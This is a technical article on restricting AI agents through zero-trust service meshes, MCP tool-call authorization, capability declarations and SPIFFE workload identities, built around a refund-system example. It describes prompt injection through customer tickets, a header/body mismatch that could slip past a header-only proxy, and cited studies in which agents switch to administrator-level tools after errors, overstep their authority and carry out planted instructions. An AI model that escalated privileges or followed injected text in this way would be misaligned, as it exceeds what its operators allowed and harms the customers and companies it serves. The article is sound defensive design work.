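# Zero-trust service meshes for AI agents: limiting each agent to a declared set of actions

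## Agents as network services, and the parts of a zero-trust mesh

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions such as `issue_refund` that the program can call on other services. Many organizations run agents like the rest of their software, as separate services in a cluster that reach databases, payment systems and each other over a network. A service mesh is a layer of proxies that carries this traffic and applies identity, encryption and access rules to it. If every message from an agent has to pass through a proxy outside the agent's control, the mesh can block any action not declared for that agent in advance.

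The proxies follow a principle called zero trust, under which no request is trusted because of its place in the network. The system checks who is making each request (authentication) and whether that caller is allowed to make it (authorization). Security engineers developed both the mesh and the principle for ordinary software, and most of that work applies to agents unchanged. The rest does not, largely because text that an agent reads can change what the agent does.

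### An agent as a service

In Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026), Roy Belio argues that an agent on Kubernetes, the common system for running containerized software across a cluster, is an HTTP service with the same needs as any other. Belio spent two weeks deploying coordinator, worker and critic agents on Kagenti, a control plane for agents that Red Hat is building.

An agent running as a network service works in a loop. A request arrives from a user, a timer or another agent. The agent's code combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the whole text to a language model, which another company often hosts outside the cluster. The model returns either an answer or a structured proposal to call one tool with certain values. If it proposes a call, the code turns the proposal into a network request, sends it to the tool's server, and adds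 the result to the text for the next model call. The model doesn't send network requests itself, but this makes little difference for access control because the code sends what the model proposes.

Most of this traffic uses either MCP (Model Context Protocol), which connects agents to tools, or A2A (Agent-to-Agent), which connects agents to one another. A2A also runs over HTTPS, and each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that describes what it offers.

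A company might handle refunds with three agents. The intake agent reads tickets to work out what customers want, the billing agent looks up orders and issues refunds, and the mail agent writes to customers. The agents use four tool servers, for tickets, orders, payments and mail, each with six tools, for a total of 24. On an open network, where any service can reach any other and no server checks its callers, every agent can use every tool, which gives 3 × 24 = 72 agent-tool pairs. The mail agent can therefore issue refunds, even though it only needs to write to customers. There are only 3 × 4 = 12 connections between agents and servers, so a rule about which agent may connect to which server allows or blocks all six of that server's tools at once.

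Real deployments are often not much stricter than this. According to Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026), agents and tools on its platform today typically identify themselves with a static ID and secret, their calls to each other carry no user identity, and some tools accept one shared token with broad access. Red Hat gives no counts and sells products in this area, but the pattern is familiar from ordinary services.

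### One tool call and its parts

An agent learns what a server offers by sending it a `tools/list` request. The server answers with each tool's name, a description in plain language, and a schema that defines the arguments. To use a tool, the agent sends `tools/call`. In the protocol version of July 2026, a refund of 40 dollars by the billing agent looks like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
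Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount_cents": 4000 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
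        { "name": "billing-agent", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

| Part | What it holds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `POST /mcp` | The server's address for MCP, the same for all its tools | Agent's configuration |
| `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` | Copies of the operation and the tool name, placed where proxies can read them | Agent's code, from the body |
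| `jsonrpc`, `id` | The message format, and a number that ties the response to the request | Agent's code |
| `method` | The operation | Agent's code |
| `name` | The tool | The model's output |
| `arguments` | The values for this call | The model's output |
| `_meta` | Protocol version, the client's name for itself, its optional features | Agent's code |

The sender sets the name in `clientInfo`, so any service could put "billing-agent" there. Access rules therefore have to use a workload identity, which is a verifiable name that the platform issues to a running service.

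The two `Mcp-` headers are new. The July release made them mandatory for requests over HTTP so that gateways can authorize a call without parsing its body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The same release removed the opening handshake and the session identifier, and each request now carries its own version and client details. Both changes help a proxy that checks requests one at a time. However, the proxy may read the header while the server acts on the body, so an agent could try to put `get_refund_status` in the header and `issue_refund` in the body. The release-candidate notes require servers to reject such a mismatch (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A proxy that looks only at headers therefore relies on the server behind it to compare the two.

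Arguments are normally sent only in the body. A server can mark individual arguments to be copied into headers, but only if they are strings, integers or true-or-false values, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). An amount can therefore be copied into a header if it is an integer number of cents, but not if its field uses the schema's general `number` type.

The response contains the tool's result, usually as text, and a flag that marks errors. The agent's code feeds this text to the model. If a customer wrote part of the text, the model receives the customer's words in the same input as the company's instructions.

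### How an agent differs from an ordinary microservice

The programmer of a conventional refund service decides where in the code it calls the payments server and under what conditions. A reviewer can read the code and list every call the service can make. Its traffic usually resembles the previous month's unless someone deploys a new version.

None of this holds for an agent. MCP's tools are designed to be "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and invoke them based on how it interprets the situation. The list of tools may change while the agent runs, so a new tool on the payments server can become available to the billing agent without any change to the agent's code. The agent's next tool call and its arguments depend on text that did not exist when anyone reviewed the program.

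Older zero-trust designs are useful for agents because they already plan for microservices under an attacker's control, which are just as unpredictable as agents. But an attacker usually needs a software flaw or a stolen credential to take over a microservice, while a sentence in a support ticket may be enough to redirect an agent. The redirected agent still has the same program, certificate and network address.

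### Zero trust in NIST's model

Companies used to protect their networks with firewalls at the perimeter, which kept strangers out but let anyone already inside reach a great deal. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published as Special Publication 800-207 by NIST, the US standards institute, instead assumes that an attacker is already on the network. It aims to make access decisions accurate and to grant each request only the access its task needs.

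The zero-trust model of Rose and colleagues has two main components. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point in the traffic's path lets the request through or blocks it. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which sends the resulting commands to the enforcement points. These commands travel on a control plane, separate from the data plane that carries the application's own messages.

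The area behind each enforcement point is what they call an implicit trust zone, where everything that has passed the check counts as trusted. They compare it to an airport boarding area, where nobody checks passengers and staff again after security. An enforcement point cannot apply rules beyond its own position, so the zone should be as small as possible. With a single gateway at the edge of the refund company's cluster, the zone is the whole cluster and contains all 72 pairs. A proxy directly in front of the payments server shrinks the zone to that server.

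The 2020 text is a little loose about how often the check should happen. Its definition refers to per-request decisions, but one of its seven tenets grants access per session and allows the evaluation to have happened "sometime recently". The difference matters for an agent because it can read a malicious ticket between two calls in the same session.

NIST SP 800-207A, the September 2023 companion document for cloud-native applications (programs made of many small services), is more definite. Services authenticate once per connection, because authenticating every request would slow each transaction, and operators keep connections short, in some configurations 15 to 30 minutes. Access decisions, however, should be made for each request. Checking an agent's identity more often would not stop a malicious ticket, because the ticket changes what the agent requests while its identity stays the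 same. Only a decision about the particular request can catch that change.

SP 800-207A lists five run-time requirements: encryption between services, authentication of the calling service, authorization of that service, authentication of the end user, and authorization of that user for the resource. It justifies the user checks on the premise that user actions trigger all requests. This premise is weaker for agents. After a customer sends one message, the billing agent may make ten calls that the customer didn't ask for and doesn't know about. The user's identity still shows whom the agent is working for, but it is poor evidence that the user wanted a given call.

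### The mesh: control plane, data plane, proxies

In a mesh, the control plane stores and distributes the configuration and access rules. The data plane consists of the proxies, which carry the traffic and enforce the rules. NIST distinguishes ingress proxies for requests that enter the cluster, sidecar proxies for traffic between services inside it, and egress proxies for requests to the outside. An agent that uses a hosted model sends requests to the outside on every turn of its loop.

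Connections between services use mutual TLS, which the proxies handle. Mutual TLS requires a certificate from both sides, whereas ordinary TLS on the web requires only the server to prove its identity. In a mesh, each certificate contains the workload's identity.

In the classic layout each service has a sidecar, a proxy of its own that intercepts everything the service sends or receives. The refund call then takes this route:

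1. The billing agent's code opens a connection to the payments server, and the agent's sidecar intercepts it.
2. This sidecar connects to the one beside the payments server. Each verifies the other's certificate, and they encrypt the link.
3. The sidecar at the payments server reads the HTTP request and compares the caller's identity and the request with its rules. Where a rule needs more context than the proxy has, the proxy can ask an external authorization service.
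4. If the rules permit the call, the proxy hands it to the server. Otherwise it returns a refusal, and the server never receives the call.

NIST's sample rule lets one service call another only on port 443, with the HTTP method GET and the path `/public`. This works for web services that give each function its own path. In MCP, however, looking up a payment and refunding one are both POST requests to the same path, so a rule of this form would have to allow both or neither. A rule that also checks the tool name in the header can allow one and block the other.

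Running a sidecar beside every service uses memory and processor time. Istio, a widely used open-source mesh, offers an alternative called ambient mode, which reached general availability in November 2024, according to DevOpsCube's *Istio Architecture*. Ambient mode splits the sidecar's work between two kinds of proxy, according to Istio's *Overview*. One ztunnel proxy runs on each node (a machine in the cluster) and serves all the services there. It handles mutual TLS and rules about connections but does not parse HTTP. Operators who want rules about requests add a waypoint proxy, which runs apart from the services and by default covers a whole namespace (a named group of services).

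Belio ran into a practical problem with this division on Kagenti. When a test program from an unauthorized namespace tried to reach the agents, ztunnel reset the connection before any HTTP exchange. But ztunnel did not enforce a rule that limited callers to certain HTTP methods, because that requires a waypoint. Belio's project needed only separation by namespace, so it did not use one. In the refund system, an operator without a waypoint could allow or block each of the 12 links but could not tell the 72 pairs apart.

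SP 800-207A excluded sidecar-less meshes as too new, and NIST (2024) later published a separate threat analysis of the proxy models as SP 800-233. In its summary of the draft, Tetrate, a company that sells Istio-based software, says the ambient layout probably offers the best balance of resource use and risk. For highly critical services, it recommends a sidecar for each instance, so that a compromise stays within that instance. An agent that can move money looks like a case for sidecars, but the most likely problems with such an agent start in the text its model reads, and the proxy layout does not affect that.

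### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Zero trust restates much older ideas. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed design principles for shared computers, and two of those principles underlie what a mesh does for agents.

Least privilege means that each program should run with only the permissions its task requires. This limits the damage that an error or an attack can do through the program.

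Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed in the meantime. NIST sets similar requirements for the proxies, whose enforcement must be impossible to bypass, verifiable, and independent of the application's code. An agent therefore must not be able to route around its proxy, and a list of forbidden tools inside the agent's own program does not qualify, because it is part of the application's code.

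Even with perfect mediation, a user can direct a program to do something that the program is allowed to do but the user is not. Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, where the deputy is a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no access to the billing file ran the compiler and named that file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

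The billing agent is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose a customer writes in a ticket that order A-1042 also qualifies for a refund, but the order belongs to someone else. If the model accepts this claim, the agent calls `issue_refund`, a tool it needs for its work, under its own identity. A proxy that checks the caller and the tool will find both correct. Least privilege stops the customer from reaching the ticket archive or the mail server through the billing agent, but it does not stop the agent from issuing a refund that the customer isn't owed.

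### Three meanings of "capability"

Hardy's remedy was capability-based security. The word "capability" means different things in AI and in security.

In AI research, a capability is something a model can do, such as writing working code or finding flaws in software. No one grants this ability, and a proxy can't remove it. In discussions of deployment, the word often means a permission on a list, as when a team declares that the billing agent has "the refund capability". The agent doesn't hold this permission itself, because the list is a record that another component consults.

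In capability-based security, a capability is an unforgeable token that both names an object and gives its holder the right to use it. A program cannot even refer to an object unless it has a token for it. Hardy's user would have had to hand the compiler a token for the output file, and could not have directed it to the billing file because the user had no token for that file. A capability token for an agent applies the same idea. It is a signed, short-lived credential for, say, one refund on one order.

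MCP uses "capability" both in a sense of its own and in the security sense. The "capabilities" that its clients and servers declare are protocol features, such as whether a server announces changes to its tool list, and they grant no permission. The same specification uses the security sense when it warns that a handle "is a name, not a capability". A handle is an identifier, such as a shopping-basket number, that one call returns and a later call passes back. A server should check the caller's authorization each time it receives a handle, because knowing the handle doesn't prove that the caller is authorized to use it.

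### What the design trusts

The threat model treats the language model's output as untrusted, along with every request the agent sends as a result. A request can go wrong because of prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material the agent reads. It can also go wrong because the model makes a plain error, such as confusing two order numbers, or pursues a goal its operators did not intend. The proxy does not need to distinguish these causes, because every request reaches it as an ordinary HTTP request. The designer therefore doesn't have to detect manipulated text, but the proxy also can't tell a harmful call within the agent's permissions from a useful one.

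The tool servers are only partly trusted. The design relies on them to execute only the call they receive, but it doesn't trust the content they return, which may include text from customers or strangers. MCP requires clients to distrust even a tool's description of its own behavior unless the server is trusted. The protocol also recommends that a human be able to deny any call. A refund system that runs overnight may have no one watching, so the proxies' rules have to block some of the calls a person would have denied.

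A zero-trust mesh relies completely on its proxies, the keys that sign identities, and the policy. An attacker who controls any of these does not need to trick a model, and Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process first among the threats to a zero-trust architecture. Operators can protect proxies and keys with established methods. The policy depends more on judgment, because someone has to decide which of the 72 pairs are needed to refund customers.

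## Writing down what each agent may do

The refund company records that decision in a capability declaration, a reviewed, machine-readable list of what each agent may reach and do. Writing the list starts with the agent's tasks, because a team that starts with the tools an agent already has will usually find a reason to keep each one.

### From tasks to a list

The team lists the steps of each task and the tools each step can't be done without. For a refund, the agent needs `read_ticket` and `add_note` to read the ticket and record the order number and reason, `get_order` and `issue_refund` to make the payment, and `send_reply` to message the customer. The other 19 tools stay off the list, including the ones that look harmless.

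The team also decides how narrow each permission should be and gives every agent an owner. The owner, a person or group, approves changes to the agent's entry in the declaration and has to explain them later. The declaration goes into the same repository as the agents' code. A developer who wants to give the billing agent another tool has to change a line in this file, and a second person has to read the change before it takes effect.

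```yaml
review_by: 2027-01-15
agents:
  intake:
    task: read refund tickets and record what the customer wants
    owner: support-team
    allow:
      tickets: [read_ticket, add_note]
  billing:
    task: look up the order and refund it
    owner: payments-team
    allow:
      orders: [get_order]
      payments: [issue_refund]
    limits:
      issue_refund: { amount_cents: { max: 10000 } }
  mail:
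    task: tell the customer the outcome
    owner: support-team
    allow:
      mail: [send_reply]
```

These entries permit 5 of the 72 agent-tool pairs. The 100-dollar limit and the review date are examples. A complete file would also name the language-model host each agent contacts and the agents it may pass work to. The file blocks nothing until an operator translates it into the policy format the proxies read.

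### How narrow to make each permission

| Level | Billing agent's entry | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Server | `orders`, `payments` | All 12 tools on the two servers |
| Tool | `get_order`, `issue_refund` | A refund of any amount on any order |
| Argument | The same, up to 100 dollars per refund | Any number of small refunds on any order |
| Time | The same, for ten minutes after a ticket arrives | The same refunds within those ten minutes |

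Declaring access by server would open 4 of the 12 connections in the refund system, and therefore 24 of the 72 pairs. Naming the tools cuts the 24 pairs to five and adds a few words to the file. Limiting arguments as well creates more work, because the 100-dollar limit also blocks the refund of a 140-dollar coat, which someone then has to handle. A reasonable default is to name tools everywhere and add limits on arguments where a single call can move money, delete data or send something outside the company.

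*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds a level for how much data a permitted tool returns. For example, `get_order` may return the customer's address and phone number along with the price, although billing needs only the price and payment status.

Sometimes several different lists satisfy least privilege. Suppose the payments server also had a tool that returns what a customer paid. Billing could then work with either that tool or `get_order`, and neither list would contain the other. A reviewer would have to judge whether it is worse to expose payment histories or addresses. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies this problem in published catalogs of permissions.

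### Agents use spare permissions even without an attacker

Unneeded tools on the list matter mainly because agents may use them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents do this, using eleven models and 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three with ordinary permissions and three with broader ones, such as an administrator's override. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task alone, so no agent needed a broad one. The first call to an ordinary tool returned a temporary error, but a second call to the same tool worked. Broad tools worked on the first call. The researchers counted how often an agent used a broad tool within five turns while it still had an untried ordinary one.

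Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B reached 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool failures made the behavior much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. In one of the published examples, a small Qwen model had to enroll a student in a course, and the enrollment tool returned a "temporarily unreachable" error. The model only had to try again, but it switched to an administrative tool that forces the entry and skips every check.

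Production systems often have temporary errors. If the payments server timed out and the billing agent also had a tool for correcting account balances by hand, it might well use that tool to refund the customer.

Instructions and general safety training are weak remedies. Yang and colleagues added a system prompt that told agents to prefer narrow tools and to retry before escalating. This reduced the use of broad tools, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail. AgentAlign, a method that trains models to refuse harmful requests, cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful score on a separate safety test from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at reducing the use of broad tools worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

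In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model for the same purpose. In their best run of three, the share of test episodes with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. They describe such training as an additional layer that doesn't replace permission checks.

In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in ten models. They tested the models with skills, which are written descriptions of a kind of task, its usual tools and its limits. For each of 600 requests about email, online shopping and files, a model had to choose from 20 skills the least powerful one that would do the job. Claude Opus 4.7 failed in 35.5% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 52.7%, with the other models in between.

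In another 1,543 requests, the model received a skill, the full text of the skill's limits and a list of about 60 tools. Depending on the model, between 43.8% and 61.2% of the answers included a tool outside the smallest sufficient set. When the broader tool was also more convenient because it needed fewer arguments, the failure rate rose to between 75.0% and 97.8%, though this rate also counts empty answers.

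Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the eleven-model study, it used broad tools in at most 7.1% of tasks in any subject area, but in the second FORTIS test it chose excess tools 56.0% of the time. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because FORTIS counts every tool outside the minimum as excess, even one with no more power than the others. The models in FORTIS also named tools without running them. Neither figure predicts how a deployed agent will behave. FORTIS does give good evidence that models often exceed written limits they have been shown, so pasting a declaration into an agent's instructions isn't enough.

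Studies have also found that agents overstep their authority. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe coding agents that delete unrelated files or rewrite settings the user never mentioned. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) presents AuthorizationBench, a set of sandboxed tasks in which each agent has a defined boundary and some pressure to cross it. In *DelegationBench* (2026), the share of runs in which agents overstepped ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, and prompt injection was less likely to cause this than ordinary pressure was.

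Attackers can still do far more damage with the same tools. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, built a sandbox called GrantBox with ten real MCP servers and 122 tools for cloud systems, databases, email and files. They inserted malicious instructions into the agents' work and ran 500 attacks on each of four models in each of two modes, with no defenses. On average, agents carried out the attack 90.55% of the time when they chose each tool after seeing the previous result, and 79.05% of the time when they first wrote a complete plan.

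The legitimate requests in GrantBox needed 5.67 tools on average. A declaration listing only the tools needed for an average request would have blocked about 116 of the 122 tools. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and such a declaration would not block an attack that needs only the six allowed tools.

### Where the list can come from

Task descriptions, which the list above was based on, tend to leave out situations their writers didn't picture, mostly failures. If `issue_refund` times out, the billing agent can't tell whether the customer has the money, because `get_refund_status` isn't on its list. The company can add that call as a sixth pair. Or it can keep the list at five and make retries safe by having the payments server treat repeated requests for the same order as one refund.

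Observed traffic fills some of these gaps. *Log2Policy*, a method for ordinary microservices, infers from access logs which services call which and generates rules accordingly. A log misses legitimate tasks that didn't occur during recording, such as a yearly correction. An agent's log also contains calls that no task needed. If the billing agent once used an administrator's tool after a timeout, a list drafted from the log would continue to allow that call.

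Static analysis works from a program's code and needs no traffic. *Automatic Policy Generation for Inter-Service Access Control of Microservices* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents AutoArmor, the first tool to generate access rules between microservices automatically. AutoArmor finds each place in the source code where a service sends a request, then works backward through the code to the values that determine the request's destination and content. It stores the results in a graph that keeps different versions of a service separate, and generates the rules from that graph. In tests, it found every request between services and extracted 99.5% of the requests' attributes, taking about 57 seconds to analyze each service.

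DOCC Lab's *AutoArmor summary & discussion* points out that the method assumes the source code contains the legitimate calls. In an agent, the model supplies the tool name, so the analysis can trace `tools/call` back only as far as the model's output. It can still find the server addresses in the agent's configuration, which helps with the 12 connections but not the 72 pairs.

A language model can also draft the list. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) had models write the file permissions for each of 120 terminal tasks. According to Tu and Tu, the models left out access that a task required and granted access that it didn't. Reviewers need to look more closely for extra permissions because, unlike missing ones, they don't break anything. The same errors occur when a model writes a new policy during each task, and there is less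 time for review.

Published lists often allow more actions than necessary. *SkillScope* (2026) used its own detector to examine 68,312 skills in circulation and classified 6,590 of them, almost one in ten, as over-privileged.

The sources are most useful when compared with each other. A team can write the list from the tasks and then check it against a few weeks of logs from a test system. If the logs contain a call that the list doesn't cover, either the team forgot a step or the agent overreached, and a person has to decide which. The team can consider removing any permission that the logs never show in use, unless it exists for a rare case.

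### Why an agent card grants nothing

An A2A Agent Card advertises an agent's abilities to other agents, and it shouldn't be used as the declaration of what that agent may do. Billing's card might list "issues refunds" so that other agents know where to send refund requests. Whoever runs the agent writes the card, much as a client chooses its own name in MCP's `clientInfo`. If the payments server accepted cards as proof of permission, any service could give itself the right to issue refunds by publishing one. Signing the card wouldn't prevent this, because a signature only proves who published the card, and the permission has to come from the team that owns the payments server.

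A card also doesn't give its readers any rights. The mail agent can read that billing issues refunds, but this doesn't entitle it to order one. Cards describe skills in general terms, so a proxy can't determine from a skill such as "handles refunds" which of the 24 tools to open.

Cards can still help with review. If the billing agent's card lists address changes but the agent's declaration contains no tool for them, one of the two documents is out of date.

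### Can a team list an agent's needs in advance?

Many people who build agents doubt that a team can know what an agent will need, an assumption behind everything so far. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue that rules written in advance are rarely complete and often make an agent less useful, because its tasks vary so much. A practitioner's post, tianpan.co's *The OAuth Scope Your Agent Acquired Across Chained Tool Calls* (2026), describes the usual workaround. Because the model's tool calls can't be predicted, the framework starts by requesting every permission that any of the tools might need, so the list excludes almost nothing.

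The objection is strong for a personal assistant that sorts email today and books a flight tomorrow, but much weaker for the refund system, where the model chooses the steps but the company has fixed the task. Splitting the work into narrow agents makes it easier to keep each agent's list of actions short. A single refund agent would need all five tools, so the model that reads a malicious ticket could also pay out money. With three agents, the one that reads the raw ticket can only read tickets and add notes, though the attacker's text may still reach billing through those notes. The split also adds services to run and handovers between them.

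For work that doesn't split so neatly, a system can issue permissions for each task. MiniScope sits between the agent and the user's accounts, withholds the passwords and tokens from the agent, and starts with no permissions. The agent submits a plan, MiniScope works out the smallest set of permissions that covers it, and the user approves any new ones. MiniScope then checks every call against the permissions the user has granted.

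The permissions are OAuth scopes, which are the named bundles of access that services such as Gmail already define. MiniScope treats a scope that opens more tools as more sensitive. Finding the smallest set is then an integer linear program, a kind of optimization problem in which each scope is either in or out. A simple version looks like this, where w(g) is the weight of scope g and x(g) is 1 if the system grants it and 0 if not:

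```
minimize     sum of w(g) * x(g) over all scopes g
subject to   for every tool t in the plan,
             at least one scope with x(g) = 1 opens t
```

Suppose the payments server had a "refunds" scope that opens three tools and an "admin" scope that opens all six, with weights 3 and 6. For a plan that needs only `issue_refund`, the solver picks "refunds". That is better than "admin" but still opens two tools the plan doesn't use, and MiniScope doesn't claim to stop extra calls within a scope. The handwritten declaration is tighter here because it names the tool itself. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss whether there can be more than one smallest set.

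Zhu and colleagues tested the system on made-up requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. Proprietary language models given the same job found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases, and open models did so in 20–34%. The solver also found six real connectors that had more permissions than they needed. The system slowed agents by only 1–7%, but the burden on users was larger. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

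When prompts are frequent, people stop reading them. Tu and Tu cite an Anthropic finding that users accepted about 93% of manual permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably fine, but users who approve prompts out of habit will rarely catch a harmful one.

In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues try to avoid most permission prompts by deriving permission from the task itself. Under OAuth, an agent that needs to send Bob 100 dollars gets the right to make transfers in general. Under PAuth, the user's request authorizes only that transfer. This requires a precise request. "Refund my last order" doesn't identify an order, so the agent must look it up before submitting "refund order A-1042". The tests in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) include both wordings, and the server should block the vague one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises a harder problem, that a manipulated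 prompt may contain a request for more than the user intended.

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) narrow an agent's permissions at every step. Each tool has a contract that lists what it requires, what it produces, how risky it is and which approvals it needs. A program outside the model searches for the most efficient safe route to the goal and gives the model only the tools for the next step, so an agent that has to summarize an email is never given the tool for sending one. The program also withholds risky tools until the required approval is on record.

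In a benchmark with 100 tools, planted instructions led to a risky call in 25% of trials when the filter considered only usefulness, and in none when it also considered risk and approvals. The rates were the same for all seven models. The design nearly guarantees the zero, since a model can't call a tool that the system has removed. But the result holds only if an attacker's text can't create an approval, and the benchmark's approval rules are lax, since reading an email counts as approval to delete it. With a badly chosen risk setting, the method also blocked half the tasks that needed a risky tool.

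All of these methods still require something to be written down in advance. MiniScope relies on scopes that each service has defined, and step-by-step filtering needs a contract for every tool. Both describe tools instead of agents, which makes sense when the tools are stable and the tasks aren't. The refund company's tasks are stable too, so the five pairs can serve as a fixed outer limit, which a permission for a single order can narrow further.

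When the billing agent tries to refund the 140-dollar coat, the proxy blocks the request, and the ticket goes to a person who can issue the refund by hand. If this happens every day, the payments team should raise the limit in the declaration, where a second person reads the change. Giving the agent a broader tool for difficult cases would be quicker, but the studies above suggest that it would soon use the tool for easy ones.

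## Giving each agent an identity that proxies can verify

The declaration allows the billing agent to call `issue_refund`, so the proxy in front of the payments server has to verify that a caller really is the billing agent. To do this, it needs the caller's workload identity, a verifiable name that the platform issues. The name in `clientInfo` isn't enough, because the caller chooses it. The network address isn't much better, since Kubernetes may give a restarted service a new address and assign the old one to something else.

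SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for such names. The billing agent's SPIFFE ID could be:

```
spiffe://shop.example/ns/refunds/sa/billing
```

The trust domain, `shop.example`, covers all services whose identities the same authority signs. The company can choose the path after it, but on Kubernetes the path typically contains the namespace and the service account, according to KubeDojo's *Module 4.8*. A service account is the account under which Kubernetes runs a program. Anyone can type the full name into a request, so SPIFFE puts it in a signed certificate or token.

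### How SPIRE issues the certificate

SPIRE, the reference implementation of SPIFFE, consists of a central server that signs credentials and a helper program on every node. The documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI. An operator first registers the billing agent with the server:

```
SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://shop.example/ns/refunds/sa/billing
Parent ID:  spiffe://shop.example/refund-nodes
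Selectors:  k8s:ns:refunds
            k8s:sa:billing
```

The selectors are properties that a program must have to receive the name, and the parent ID limits the nodes on which it can receive it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens next:

1. In node attestation, the helper proves to the server which machine it runs on. On Amazon's cloud it sends an identity document that Amazon issued for that machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon. Elsewhere the proof may come from a Kubernetes token or a security chip.
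2. The server gives the helper a certificate of its own and the registration entries for its node.
3. The helper creates keys for the programs on its list, has the server sign a certificate for each, and stores the certificates.
4. In workload attestation, a program on the node requests its identity through a local socket. The helper learns the program's process ID from the operating system and looks up the namespace and service account in Kubernetes.
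5. If these match the selectors, the helper hands over the stored certificate and its key.

The program never presents a password, so the company doesn't have to put a secret in the agent's configuration. Segat (2026) notes in *Federating Trust Perimeters* that the local socket is unauthenticated by design, which is why the helper and the program must share a machine.

In a mesh with sidecars, the billing agent's proxy can make the request and keep the private key, so the agent's code never handles it. This fits a rule in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) that the language model must not have access to an agent's credentials. Otherwise, a planted instruction could get the model to reveal them. The document also calls static API keys an antipattern for agents, because anyone who copies one can use it, usually for a long time.

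SPIRE's certificates expire quickly, and the helper replaces each one before it expires. In the demonstration system in Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026), they last one hour. If the billing agent's certificate expires at 11:00, an attacker who copies the agent's key at 10:20 can use it for 40 minutes. Rotation doesn't help against a malicious ticket, because SPIRE keeps renewing the agent's certificate even if the agent follows the ticket's instructions.

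### How the payments proxy reads the name

When the billing agent calls the payments server, its sidecar connects to the payments sidecar and the two exchange certificates. These lines in the billing agent's certificate matter most:

```
Not After:  Oct  7 11:00:00 2026 GMT
X509v3 Subject Alternative Name:
    URI:spiffe://shop.example/ns/refunds/sa/billing
```

The payments sidecar checks that the authority for `shop.example` signed the certificate and that the certificate hasn't expired. Certificates aren't secret, so the billing sidecar also has to sign part of the handshake with its private key. If that signature matches the certificate, the payments sidecar takes the URI as the caller's name for every request on the connection. The billing sidecar checks the payments server's certificate in the same way.

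SPIFFE handles only authentication, as Segat points out. The mail agent's certificate passes the same checks as the billing agent's. The proxy rejects the mail agent's refund requests because a separate policy, translated from the declaration, doesn't list `issue_refund` for that agent.

The name also reaches only the other end of the encrypted connection. If the company puts a gateway between the billing agent and the payments server, the gateway ends the agent's connection and opens a new one under its own name. For such cases, Kasselman and colleagues describe credentials sent with the request. The agent sends a token that ties its name to a public key, plus a short-lived proof signed with the matching private key. The gateway can forward both but can't produce a new proof. The payments server then has to guard against replays, for example by rejecting a proof whose identifier it has already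 seen.

### One name per role, copy, session or task

The name above belongs to a role, so every running copy of the billing agent shares it. A company can also issue names for smaller units. Suppose the company runs four copies of each of the three agents and handles 200 tickets a day in 150 customer conversations, with all three agents working on each.

| Unit | Names in use | What a log entry identifies |
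|---|---|---|
| Role | 3 | The billing agent, in any of its copies |
| Running copy | 12 | One process |
| Session | 450 a day | One agent's work in one conversation |
| Task | 600 a day | One agent's work on one ticket |

Naming identities by role matches the declaration, which lists permissions by role. Giving each running copy its own name lets an operator cut off one misbehaving process without stopping all refunds, and helps investigators find the process that read a malicious ticket. A copy's name can include the role, as in `.../sa/billing/copy/7f3a`, so that one rule covers all copies. The rule has to match whole path segments, because a simple prefix match would also admit an account called `billing-test`.

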